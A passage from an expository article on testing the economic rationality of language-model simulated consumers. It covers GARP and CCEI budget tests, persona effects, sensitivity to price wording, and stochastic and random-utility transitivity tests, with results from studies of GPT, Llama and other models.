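Their proof extends the argument to longer circles. For each step in a circle, they compare every good's price on one trip with its price on another. Each good's price ratios multiply to one around the whole circle. Ratios that multiply to one have an average above one unless they are all equal (2 and ½ average 1.25), so if relative prices vary, the average ratio across goods must be above one on at least one step. On that step, a bundle that spreads spending evenly would be too expensive to create a revealed preference. Only a bundle concentrated on the goods with low ratios would be cheap enough, and the share of possible bundles that are this concentrated shrinks toward zero as goods are added.

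The theorem requires that price ratios stay within fixed limits and that prices keep varying across the whole range of goods. If the shop in the example added 18 goods to rice and beans but never changed the prices of the new goods, the probability of a contradiction would stay at one in nine. The theorem describes what happens eventually as the number of goods grows, so it doesn't imply that each additional good raises the area.

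To find out how soon, Crawford and Tian ran simulations with realistic prices, matching their spread to that in scanner data on nearly a million grocery transactions by 2,100 households in and around Denver between 1993 and 1995. With ten shopping trips, the area passed 0.9 at nine goods and 0.95 at 11. With 20 trips, it passed those levels at 13 and 15 goods. Even with 50 trips, it reached 0.95 by 20 goods. The area grew more slowly with the number of goods when prices were less spread out, because the budget lines then cross more often. With 25 trips, halving the spread raised the number of goods at which the area reaches 0.9 from 14 to 42.

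They also tried two kinds of remedy. The first was to assume separability, which means that the shopper's preferences within a group of goods, such as drinks, do not depend on what she buys from other groups. The researcher can then test each group as well as the whole. With 24 goods and ten trips, the area without this assumption was 0.9996. Dividing the goods into three groups of eight reduced it to 0.73, and six groups of four reduced it to 0.07. These figures are upper limits, because the full test of this form of separability is too hard to compute. A stricter form, in which the utilities of the groups add up, gave 0.66 for three groups and 0.005 for six. Assuming separability makes the test more powerful, but a subject who fails may still have consistent preferences that don't divide into those groups.

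The second remedy was to choose better budgets. One widely used laboratory design draws budget lines at random but discards those that are low for every good. With 20 goods and 25 trips, it had an area of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for budgets based on the scanner data. An adaptive design, which sets each new budget so that the subject can just afford the previous purchase, did worse than the random design. With ten goods, its area was 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the random design. When relative prices change sharply, the adaptive design can move the new budget so far in or out that it hardly crosses the others, which leaves little room for contradictory choices.

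This matters for simulated shoppers because market researchers would like to have them shop from whole product catalogues. If a persona makes ten weekly shopping trips in a store with 24 products at realistic prices, and its purchases satisfy GARP, the researcher has learned almost nothing, because a program that divided the budget at random would pass more than 999 times in 1,000.

That conclusion depends on what "random" means. Crawford and Tian's random shopper spreads money across the whole catalogue, while many actual shoppers buy only a few items. In the 20-good example, a shopper who spent the entire budget on one randomly chosen good each time would violate GARP one time in four, and would do so just as often with 200 goods. So the theorem doesn't show that the test will miss every erratic shopper. A researcher who knows how a simulated shopper is likely to go wrong should calculate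 the test's power against that kind of error.

A researcher can also regain power by having the language model make more shopping trips, as many as the test needs. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, study how many observations it takes to detect a departure from rationality of a given size. In their simulations with four goods, detecting a small departure from utility maximization required a large sample, while a large departure could be detected with far fewer observations. Tests of more specific theories generally needed fewer observations. Their results are mainly theoretical, because applying the formulas requires knowing how sharply the subject's purchases can respond to prices.

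### Simple rules that always pass

Even a test with very high power cannot distinguish one consistent subject from another. For example, take three shoppers with an income of 60, each of whom follows a crude rule. The table lists prices and quantities starting with the first good.

| Rule | Purchase at prices (2, 1) | Purchase at prices (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Spend the same amount on each good | (15, 30) | (30, 15) |
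| Buy the same quantity of each good | (20, 20) | (20, 20) |
| Buy only the cheaper good | (0, 60) | (60, 0) |

All three shoppers satisfy GARP. At the other prices, each of the first shopper's bundles would have cost 75 and each of the third's would have cost 120, both over budget. The second shopper buys the same bundle twice, so those choices can't contradict each other.

All three shoppers would have a CCEI of 1 however many budgets were added, because each rule maximizes a utility function. If x and y are the quantities of the two goods, spending equally on both maximizes x times y, buying equal quantities maximizes the smaller of x and y, and buying only the cheaper good maximizes x + y.

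Yet when the first good goes from being cheaper to being more expensive than the other, demand for it halves from 30 to 15 under the first rule, stays at 20 under the second, and falls from 60 to 0 under the third. A company setting a price would draw different conclusions from the three simulations, and a consistency test would give it no reason to prefer any of them.

A language model could follow one of these rules for every persona it plays. Splitting the money evenly, for example, requires no information about the person, so a model might be perfectly consistent while ignoring the persona. The test can't distinguish this from a model that carefully simulates someone who likes even splits.

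### What past choices imply about the next one

Even when the choices come from the person of interest, many utility functions can fit the same list of purchases, and they can predict different choices at new prices. Afriat's construction gives only one of them. Suppose Maria has 60 to spend and buys (20, 20) at prices (2, 1). She may always buy equal quantities, or she may always spend two-thirds of her money on the first good. Both habits fit her purchase, and both maximize a utility function. If the prices change to (1, 2), she will buy (20, 20) again in the first case and (40, 10) in the second.

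*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) shows how to forecast purchases without choosing a formula for utility. The forecast is the set of all bundles Maria could buy at the new prices such that her past and new choices together satisfy GARP.

At prices (1, 2), her old bundle of (20, 20) still costs exactly 60, so whatever she buys now must rank at least as high as the old bundle. But if the new bundle would have been strictly cheaper on the earlier trip, her earlier purchase shows that she ranks it below the old one. GARP rules out that combination, which would occur if she bought fewer than 20 units of the first good. It therefore predicts that she will buy between 20 and 60 units.

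Another past choice can set an upper limit. Suppose Maria once had 84 to spend at prices (1, 4) and bought (36, 12). At the new prices, that bundle also costs exactly 60, and the same reasoning rules out buying more than 36 units of the first good. Together, the two past choices narrow the forecast from 0–60 units to 20–36. They set limits on both sides because the first good was relatively more expensive than now on one earlier trip and relatively cheaper on the other.

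GARP restricts how one person's choices fit together, so it narrows the forecast of Maria's next choice only through her previous ones. If she has made no previous choices, GARP allows any bundle on the budget line, because a single purchase cannot be inconsistent. If a simulated Maria makes 25 consistent choices, those choices limit what the simulation will do next, but not what the real Maria will do.

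This suggests a useful check for digital twins. Their makers already have data on the person, so they can test whether the twin's choices fall within that person's range. A twin that always bought the cheaper good would be perfectly consistent with itself, but it would buy 60 units at the new prices, well outside Maria's range. A twin that followed the equal-spending rule would buy 30, which is inside the range. That doesn't prove the second twin is right, because 22 and 35 are also inside the range.

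If the person's own record violates GARP, no forecast can make the whole list consistent, so the researcher has to allow some slack. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2008) does so by measuring how much tastes would have to shift to explain the violations. It also uses statistical estimates of how purchases change with income to help narrow the range of possible responses to a price change.

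Larger samples reduce the ambiguity about which rule a subject follows. Gauthier and colleagues prove that if purchases respond smoothly to prices, and the researcher observes enough randomly chosen budgets, any equally smooth rule that fits the data must be close on average to the subject's actual rule. Again, this applies only to the subject who made the choices. A thousand answers from a language model can show precisely how the model behaves in that role, but they don't establish how the person it simulates would behave.

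### Completeness and restrictiveness

Economists who compare theories of behavior have developed separate measures for how well a theory predicts and how much it rules out. Completeness measures prediction. It compares the theory's error on real choices with two benchmarks, the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that anyone could achieve with the same information:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

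If the naive error is 10, the theory's error is 7 and the lowest possible error is 6, the theory is 75 percent complete. The lowest possible error is usually above zero because people facing the same question give different answers.

*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) added restrictiveness, which measures how badly the theory fits invented data. The researcher generates many random patterns of behavior that meet some basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less. For each pattern, the researcher fits the theory as closely as possible and divides the remaining error by the naive guess's error. The theory's restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. Zero means the theory can fit anything, and 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the naive guess.

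Selten's area also measures flexibility, but it counts only the patterns that a theory fits exactly. Liang points out that it can therefore give the same score to a theory with a clear structure, such as one in which a larger prize always raises a gamble's value, and to one that allows an arbitrary collection of outcomes. Restrictiveness accounts for near misses, and a computer can estimate it even when nobody has worked out exactly which patterns the theory allows.

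A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, predicts very well how people value simple gambles with two outcomes. But a popular version of it has a restrictiveness of only 0.28 for such gambles, so it would also have fitted most invented data well. Its success is therefore weak evidence that it describes human behavior correctly. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model, which describes how people play unfamiliar games, fitted real play much better than it fitted random patterns. This is stronger evidence that it captures a regularity in behavior.

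When the more complete of two theories is also the less restrictive, these measures do not determine which is better. Cueva proposes a single score for such cases, based on how briefly one can describe the data using each theory, after a penalty for flexibility.

Researchers can calculate restrictiveness entirely from invented data, but completeness, like any measure of predictive accuracy, requires data on human choices.

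The right restrictions could still improve predictions. Liang describes work by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues, who compared economic models of risky choice with flexible machine-learning algorithms. The algorithms predicted better when the training and test data came from the same setting, but the economic models predicted better in a new setting with different gambles. People most want to use simulations in new settings. However, those economic models made much more specific assumptions than GARP does, and the researchers had first fitted them to human choices.

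## What do simulated subjects score on budget tests?

On the standard laboratory task, large language models usually score higher than people. Chen and colleagues published the first comparison in 2023, and later experiments have largely copied it. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed their 25-budget task 100 times in each of its four versions (risk, time, sharing and food). The researchers also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and randomly assigned them to the standard task or one of two variants. One variant reworded the prices, and the other replaced free allocation with a menu.

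### Scores on the standard task

The table gives the average CCEI in each version.

| | People, standard task | GPT-3.5, standard task | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The standard task was demanding enough to make these scores informative, since 99.9 percent of random choosers violated GARP on the same budgets. GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP exactly in 95 of its 100 runs on risk, 89 on time, 81 on sharing and 92 on food. People also scored well, above the average of 0.918 that Chen and colleagues calculated from earlier human experiments.

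A subject can score well by always choosing near one corner of the budget, so the researchers also checked whether demand fell as prices rose. For each subject, they calculated the rank correlation between the relative price of the two goods and the relative quantities bought, where −1 means that a higher relative price always goes with a lower relative quantity. Across the four versions, the averages ranged from −0.95 to −0.99 for GPT-3.5 and from −0.67 to −0.83 for people. On this measure too, the model was more regular than the people it was supposed to resemble, although the correlation shows only how reliably demand falls, not how far.

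GPT-4 did equally well. In *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) told it to act as a human decision maker in the risk task, and it averaged 0.998. It scored well above the people in the 2014 experiment by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, whose design they used.

Small models are less consistent. In 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks with two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the risk task, both large models averaged 1.000, while Qwen averaged 0.980 and Llama 0.953. Llama's score was significantly lower than people's scores in the 2023 experiment. On the sharing task, all four models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999.

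Wang and colleagues also tried to tell the models from people by their scores alone. They drew one score from a model and one from a person, judged which was more likely to have come from the human distribution, and repeated this 10,000 times. All four models passed, and random choosers failed. But because the test compares single scores, it can miss differences in variation. If 1 is the most common human score, a model that scores 1 on every run will pass easily, even though people's scores vary.

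### Rewording the prices

In the standard task, the model reads how many units one point buys, while the reworded version gives the number of points one unit costs. The budgets are identical, and a single division converts one wording into the other. Yet with the reworded prices, GPT-3.5's average score on sharing fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88 percent of runs scored below 0.9.

The model's response to prices nearly disappeared as well. The average correlation between relative price and relative quantity was −0.05 on risk, −0.12 on time and −0.50 on food. On sharing it was +0.27, so the model tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become relatively expensive. Chen and colleagues report that people's scores also fell with the new wording, but by much less.

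GPT-3.5 did well with a wording common in economics laboratories but badly with one that states prices per unit, as shops do. This is a problem for anyone who simulates consumers.

The menu caused a similar drop, and the model chose the extreme options much more often. When Wang and colleagues repeated this variant, the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 barely changed, but on risk Llama's fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen's from 0.980 to 0.902. Putting all 25 budgets in one prompt also lowered only the small models' scores, with Llama's score on sharing falling to 0.756. Sensitivity to the answer format therefore seems to fade as models improve. The same may be true of sensitivity to price wording, but Wang and colleagues did not vary that, so the test that produced the most striking failure in the 2023 experiment still needs to be repeated on later models.

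Each of these scores measures consistency among answers given under a single wording. A subject with stable preferences should also be consistent across both wordings. A researcher could test this by pooling the choices from both and calculating a single CCEI.

People sometimes contradict themselves when a question is reworded. In a pair of questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people first imagine receiving $1,000 and choose between a certain gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. Most take the certain $500. They then imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most now gamble, although both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

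In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models this and other classic questions. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer as most people on four of six questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on only one. A model might therefore be almost perfectly consistent over 25 budgets in the same format and still choose inconsistently, as people do, when the format changes.

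### Tastes unlike people's

Because most subjects were close to consistent on the standard task, Chen and colleagues could estimate the utility functions behind their choices. For sharing and food they used

U(x, y) = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where x and y are the quantities of the two goods. The weight α measures how much the subject cares about the first good. The curvature ρ, which is at most 1, measures how readily the subject switches to whichever good is cheaper. The function for risk and time has a slightly different form, but its parameters play the same roles. The estimates below pool all the subjects of each kind.

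| First good | Weight, people | Weight, GPT-3.5 | Curvature, people | Curvature, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two payoffs (risk) | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Money today (time) | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Money for oneself (sharing) | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Meat (food) | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

Some of these differences are large. If a point is worth the same to the subject and to the stranger, a subject with the human estimates keeps about 82 of the 100 points, while one with the model's estimates keeps about 52, even though both would have a CCEI of 1.

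The weight and curvature estimated for GPT-3.5 are also both close to 0.5 in all four versions. If both were exactly 0.5, the best choice would satisfy x/y = (price of y / price of x)². The ratio of spending on x to spending on y would then be (price of y / price of x), so the subject would divide the points in proportion to how much one point buys. If a point buys $1 in asset A and 50 cents in asset B, about 67 points go to A and 33 to B. A subject could follow this rule without any view on risk, patience, generosity or meat. The pooled estimates do not prove that GPT-3.5 followed it, since they could average over several habits, but they are very close to what the rule would produce.

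Whether a model puts more or less weight on the better of two payoffs than people do can depend on which people it is compared with. In the 2023 experiment, people gave the better payoff extra weight, while GPT-3.5 weighted the two almost equally. Kim and colleagues found the reverse when they compared GPT-4 with the people in Choi's experiment. Their estimates imply a weight on the better payoff of about 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for an average person. The two models' weights were similar and the human weights differed more, though this comparison is rough because the studies used different estimation methods.

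Averages can also exaggerate a difference. Kim and colleagues estimated GPT-4's risk aversion at 0.59 and the human average at 3.26. But a few extremely cautious people raised that average. Three-quarters of the human sample scored below 0.95, and GPT-4's score was close to the human median.

Chen and colleagues also estimated preferences for each subject separately and found that people differed from one another much more than runs of GPT-3.5 did. Raising the temperature increased the spread of the curvature estimates for GPT-3.5 but left their averages about the same.

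Later models show the same narrowness in other tasks. Wang and colleagues had their four models play one-shot games about sharing, cooperation and risk. On their measure of the spread of decisions, people scored 0.231, GPT-4o 0.054 and DeepSeek-V3 0.030. When GPT-4o divided money with another player, it gave away exactly half in all 100 runs. The small models varied more, and Llama's spread of 0.218 was close to the human figure. Among these four, the models with the most consistent budget choices also varied least in the games.

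### Personas

Chen and colleagues found that demographic personas, an obvious way to restore variety, did not change GPT-3.5's CCEI, response to prices or estimated preferences. They told the model to act as, for example, a "young child decision maker", an elderly one, or one with an elementary school or college education. Other prompts specified gender or ethnicity. By contrast, both consistency and preferences differed between demographic groups in the study's human sample and in earlier studies.

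The researchers found the result somewhat reassuring because it suggests that users would get decisions of equal quality whatever their background. But it is a serious failure for a simulation, because a market researcher who simulated children and pensioners this way would find them all behaving like the same shopper.

Personas have had just as little effect on the CCEI in later models. Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas, including a mathematician, a journalist, a legislator and an economist, and described the occupations with lists of typical job tasks. They compared each persona with a no-persona version across four models and two budget tasks, and none of the 112 comparisons showed a significant difference in the CCEI.

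In the games, though, personas changed the models' decisions in 36 percent of comparisons. Occupations had an effect in 48 percent and other demographic descriptions in 26 percent. So a persona can change what a later model chooses without changing how consistently it chooses. These changes may not resemble real differences between groups. Wang and colleagues cite work in which male and female personas moved a model's answers in the same direction, compared with having no persona, so most of that movement cannot have been a difference between men and women.

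Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a very different result. Agents built on OpenAI's o1-mini had an average CCEI of only 0.127 when their instructions made them biotechnology experts, and 0.298 when they were economists. *Revealed Rationality* repeats the finding as evidence that expert roles reduce consistency. There are good reasons to distrust it:

- Wen attributes a CCEI of 0.873 for GPT to the 2023 experiment, where the averages on the standard task were between 0.997 and 0.999.
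- One passage describes all the agents as o1-mini with different instructions. Another describes the basic agents as simple decision rules and the experts as specially trained models. If the underlying systems differed, the persona may not have caused the difference in scores.
- Wen describes one column of results as each agent's correlation with human decisions, yet the figure for humans themselves is −0.75. That is almost exactly the average human correlation between price and quantity in the 2023 experiment, so the column seems to measure something else.

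The scores are also implausibly low. With two goods, a CCEI of 0.127 means that on each of two trips, the bundle the subject bought on the other would have cost only about an eighth of the budget. The average run would have to contain a pair of choices that bad. Random choosers averaged above 0.8 in the two experiments that Andreoni and colleagues analyzed, although the budgets there were different. A mistake in recording the answers or calculating the index is a more plausible explanation for 0.127 than a job description. Wang and colleagues also found no change in the CCEI when they gave four models an economist persona.

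A record of past choices may reveal more about a person than a label does. Kim and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as a recommendation system, so the evidence bears only indirectly on digital twins. They generated each customer's past choices from a utility function fitted to a real person, then asked GPT-4 for recommendations the customer would like. After one past choice, the recommendations were unrelated to the customer's risk aversion. After ten or more, they were related to it, and increasingly so as the record grew to 175 choices. The recommendations reflected much less of how customers weighted the better payoff against the worse one, however long the record.

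### What could produce a high score

Skill at arithmetic is one possible explanation for consistent choices. A subject that can calculate what each allocation would yield, and that pursues a fixed aim, will choose consistently. This explanation fits the advantage of large models over small ones, and the finding in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were generally more consistent in risky choices than conversational models. But skill at arithmetic doesn't give a subject a fixed aim. And if GPT-3.5 had been calculating payoffs on the standard task, adding one division should not have lowered its score on sharing to 0.698, unless the model had trouble with division.

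A fixed splitting rule explains more of the results. Dividing the points in proportion to the stated numbers gives a perfect score on the standard task, because the larger number marks the better deal. With reworded prices, the larger number marks the more expensive good, so a model that kept using this rule would buy equal quantities at every price. If it favored the larger number more strongly, it would buy relatively more of a good as its relative price rose. GPT-3.5's demand was nearly flat on risk and time and rose with price on sharing, which is roughly what this mistake would produce. Proportional splitting alone cannot explain the results, because always buying equal quantities would have kept the score at 1. The model must have favored the larger number more than proportionally or switched between rules.

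Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may instead fall back on the midpoint when the wording is unfamiliar, because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in text about dividing things. For menus, they suggest that it falls back on the first or last option. Either habit would lower the score only if the model followed it inconsistently. For example, a model might spend all 100 points on good A when A costs 2 points and B costs 1, then spend everything on B when the prices are reversed. Each bundle would have cost half the budget at the other prices, so the CCEI is 0.5.

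The third possibility is that the model is recalling its training data. The standard wording appears in many published experiments, and economics textbooks often show consumers dividing a budget between two goods. According to Kim and colleagues, the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 extended to September 2021, seven years after Choi's experiment appeared. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) warns that knowledge of published research can make a simulation more realistic, but can also make a fragile one look robust because the model is repeating memorized results. In a budget test, the model might have learned what a sensible answer looks like without learning anything about the person it is playing.

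Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If arithmetic is responsible, the score should not change when the problem is reworded but the budgets stay the same. If the model is following a fixed rule, a vegetarian persona will still divide the points between meat and tomatoes according to price. If it is relying on recall, the score should fall on problems that published experiments rarely use, such as budgets with quantity discounts. The vegetarian test is the most useful for simulation because it would also show whether the persona affects the choices.

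### Simulated households and newer models

Simulated economies would suit budget tests because their households face changing wages and prices over many periods. In older simulations, the researcher writes down a utility function and trains each household by trial and error to maximize it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one such simulation with 10,000 households. These households' choices are consistent by design, except where training is imperfect. A household played by a language model is given no utility function, so a GARP test could show whether its choices are consistent with maximizing one.

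Simul

ations have mostly been assessed by measures other than budget tests. In EconAgent, which *Shachi* (2025) reimplements, language models decide how much each household works and consumes. *Shachi* ran it with 100 agents for 240 simulated months and assessed the resulting economies by output, unemployment, inflation and inequality. *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) also has simulated households decide how much to work and consume, while they exchange opinions about the economy. Its economy has only one consumption good, so there are no baskets of products to compare. A researcher could still treat time off as a second good, with the wage as its price, but would have to assume that a household's taste for time off does not depend on its savings or on the opinions it has heard.

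*S$^2$-MAS* (2026), a framework for simulating whole societies, comes closer to a rationality test. It compares its households with a benchmark household that chooses each month what share of its resources to spend, from a menu of 33 shares. The benchmark maximizes the utility function u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) with γ = 2, where c is consumption, and discounts the future by about 4 percent a year. This standard is much narrower than GARP, because a household that consistently maximized some other utility function would differ from the benchmark but still be rational.

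The framework includes a second benchmark, for which the researchers fitted the discount rate to consumption before a policy change. The fitted rate was the most patient they allowed, close to zero. If they had used only the standard 4 percent rate, they could have mistaken a difference in patience for a failure of rationality.

The budget experiments do not cover the latest models. The newest versions that Wang and colleagues tested date from November 2024 and March 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Current models would probably score close to 1 on the standard task, and they are unlikely to have trouble with a single division. It is harder to guess whether their preferences vary as much as people's do, or whether a persona changes those preferences in the right direction.

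*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests models available in June 2026, but it records the model's own choice among two or three labeled portfolios, with no persona and no budget to divide.

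## How is transitivity tested when answers vary, and whose preferences are being tested?

A budget test treats each answer as the subject's settled choice. But a language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so it may choose A over B in one run and B over A in the next. People also change their answers when asked the same question again. Researchers who offer two options at a time therefore usually test how often the subject chooses each option rather than any single answer.

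Suppose a simulated commuter chooses the bus over the train, the train over the car, and the car over the bus. Three questions of this kind have eight possible sets of answers, and two of the eight are circular, one in each direction. A subject who flips a coin each time therefore produces a circle one time in four. Even a subject with a fixed ranking who gives the wrong answer one time in ten produces a circle 9 percent of the time. A subject who really has circular preferences, making each of the commuter's three choices with probability 0.8, gives circular answers only 52 percent of the time, so a single round of questions would miss the circularity almost half the time.

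### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Let P(A over B) be the probability that the subject picks A when offered A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is also at least 1/2. If this holds throughout a set of options, a researcher can rank them so that the subject picks the higher-ranked option of any pair at least half the time. A commuter who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time, violates the condition.

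Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C). If those two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the weak condition requires P(A over C) to be at least 0.5, and the strong condition requires at least 0.8. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains the idea behind the strong condition. If every option has a place on a single scale and only distance matters, A and C are at least as far apart as A and B or B and C, so the choice between A and C should be at least as predictable. According to *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), a subject with a fixed utility for each option plus a random error satisfies both conditions.

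Sensible shoppers can violate the strong condition. Suppose Maria is torn between two very different laptops and picks each half the time. If she can buy the first laptop at its original price or for a dollar less, she always takes the lower price. The strong condition then requires her to choose the discounted laptop over the second one every time, even though saving a dollar would barely affect such a hard decision. The weak condition requires her to choose it only at least half the time.

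### The random utility inequality

In a random utility model, the subject draws a utility function before each choice and maximizes it. With a few options, this amounts to drawing a complete ranking and picking the option it ranks higher. P(A over B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. The subject's tastes can vary widely between choices, but each ranking is transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies this model to patients with damage to the front of the brain.

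For three options, the model implies

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is because any strict ranking of three options agrees with either one or two of these three preferences. A ranking that agreed with all three, or with none, would be circular. The average number of agreements across rankings must therefore also lie between 1 and 2.

The upper limit is easiest to see in a population with three equally common types of people.

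| Ranking, best first | Prefers A to B | Prefers B to C | Prefers C to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of the population | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Everyone in this population has transitive preferences, yet two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The population as a whole therefore violates weak stochastic transitivity, but it satisfies the random utility inequality because the three shares sum to exactly 2, the maximum allowed.

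If each share were 0.8, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture of transitive people could produce. Careless mistakes would not explain it either, because if people sometimes hit the wrong button, each share moves toward 1/2 and the sum toward 1.5, which is further inside the limits.

A subject can also pass the weak test and fail the random utility test. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give the example of a subject who always picks A over B and B over C but picks A over C only half the time. The weak condition allows this, but random utility does not, because a subject who always ranks A above B and B above C must always pick A over C. The sum here is 2.5.

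Checking every group of three options fully tests the random utility model for choices between pairs when there are at most five options. Larger sets require checking further conditions. For seven options, Wasson and colleagues used a computer to search for a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the observed probabilities.

A subject who flips a coin on every question passes both tests, since the probabilities are all 1/2, which satisfy the weak condition and add up to 1.5. Random choosers nearly always fail a well-designed budget test, but here a subject may pass without having any preferences. To rule out such subjects, some researchers add a stricter test, in which the subject must follow a single ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair.

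### One persona, one model or a population

The three types in the table could be three groups of people with fixed tastes or three moods of one person. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a researcher can tell them apart only by tracking who gave which answers. People with fixed rankings never give circular answers, but a person who picks one of the three rankings at random for each question gives them a third of the time, which is more often than someone who answers by flipping a coin.

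Researchers testing whether a language model's preferences are transitive have to specify whether they are testing one persona, one model or a simulated population. If the prompt is only "you are a shopper", each new conversation may portray a different shopper, and a thousand answers may be closer to those of a crowd than to those of one inconsistent person. If the prompt describes a particular retired nurse in detail, a thousand answers are more like the same nurse answering repeatedly. Researchers may instead be interested in a simulated market of 500 personas. Majorities in that market may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which isn't a flaw because majorities of real people can do the same, but that cycle would be odd in the nurse's answers.

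Pooling answers from different units can hide violations of transitivity. If one persona always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and another always makes the opposite choices, their average choice rate is 1/2 for every pair, which passes both tests.

Pooling can also create violations of weak stochastic transitivity, as this example from Wasson and colleagues shows.

| | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) |
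|---|---|---|---|
| First subject, ranking A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second subject, ranking B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Each subject is consistent, but the average favors A over B, B over C and C over A. The random utility test avoids this problem because averaging subjects who all satisfy it always gives a result that satisfies it. A violation in the pooled answers therefore means that at least one subject violates it.

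That guarantee requires the same mix of subjects to answer every question. Suppose the researcher asks only people with the ranking A, B, C about A and B, only those with the ranking B, C, A about B and C, and only those with the ranking C, A, B about C and A. Each group is unanimous and the sum is 3, although everyone's preferences are transitive. Separate calls to a language model could have the same effect if the wording of each question led the model to simulate a different kind of person. For example, a question about organic milk might suggest a richer shopper than a question about instant noodles.

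Wasson and colleagues found that pooling made a large difference. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a student copying a classmate's answers. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six scenario groups and two presentation orders, and each set covered seven kinds of violation. Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and only 13 satisfied the random utility model. But when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both. Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed the random utility test on every separate set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from that model's separate sets.

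Some of the variation between sets may be reasonable, since the scenarios differed in content and severity. The effect of presentation order is harder to justify. Reversing the two scenarios in each question changed the model's ranking, or the way it failed to produce one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. These models answered without personas, but researchers face the same problem when they average a simulated person's answers over several prompts before testing them.

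### Testing a population on budgets

Economists have long had to test populations because many household surveys observe each household only once. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) calls the random utility model the cornerstone for understanding a population's decisions. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter published a general condition in 1990 that choice probabilities must meet to fit this model. For any list of possible choices, from any budgets or menus, the sum of their probabilities cannot exceed the largest number of them that a single utility-maximizer could make. For the list "A over B, B over C, C over A", that number is two, which gives the upper limit in the inequality above.

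The same condition applies to the rice-and-beans shopper, whose two purchases contradict each other only if she spends less than a third of her money on the cheaper good on both trips. A consistent shopper can do this on at most one trip. So if one random sample of people faces the first budget and another faces the second, the shares who buy this way cannot add up to more than 100 percent if everyone is consistent. Shares of 70 and 50 percent would mean that at least 20 percent of the population would contradict themselves if they faced both budgets.

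Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye turned this reasoning into a statistical test in 2018. They cut each budget into pieces at the points where other budgets cross it, because all the choices within a piece reveal the same preferences. They then list every combination of pieces that a consistent shopper could choose, and look for a mixture of these shoppers that reproduces the observed share of choices in each piece. If no mixture fits exactly, they calculate whether the gap is too large to be sampling error.

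A population test can miss a lot of individual inconsistency. If half of each sample makes the lopsided purchase, the shares add up to exactly 100 percent and the population passes, but anywhere from none to half of the people could be contradicting themselves across the two budgets. Researchers with household surveys often have to accept this, but those with simulated subjects can test every persona on every budget. The population test is still useful for comparing a simulation with a survey that observed each person once.

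### The transitivity benchmark and its successor

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama models without giving any of them a persona. Six were from the Llama 2 family and four from Llama 3, and they included both base models and chat or instruct models. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat or instruct model has had further training to follow requests.

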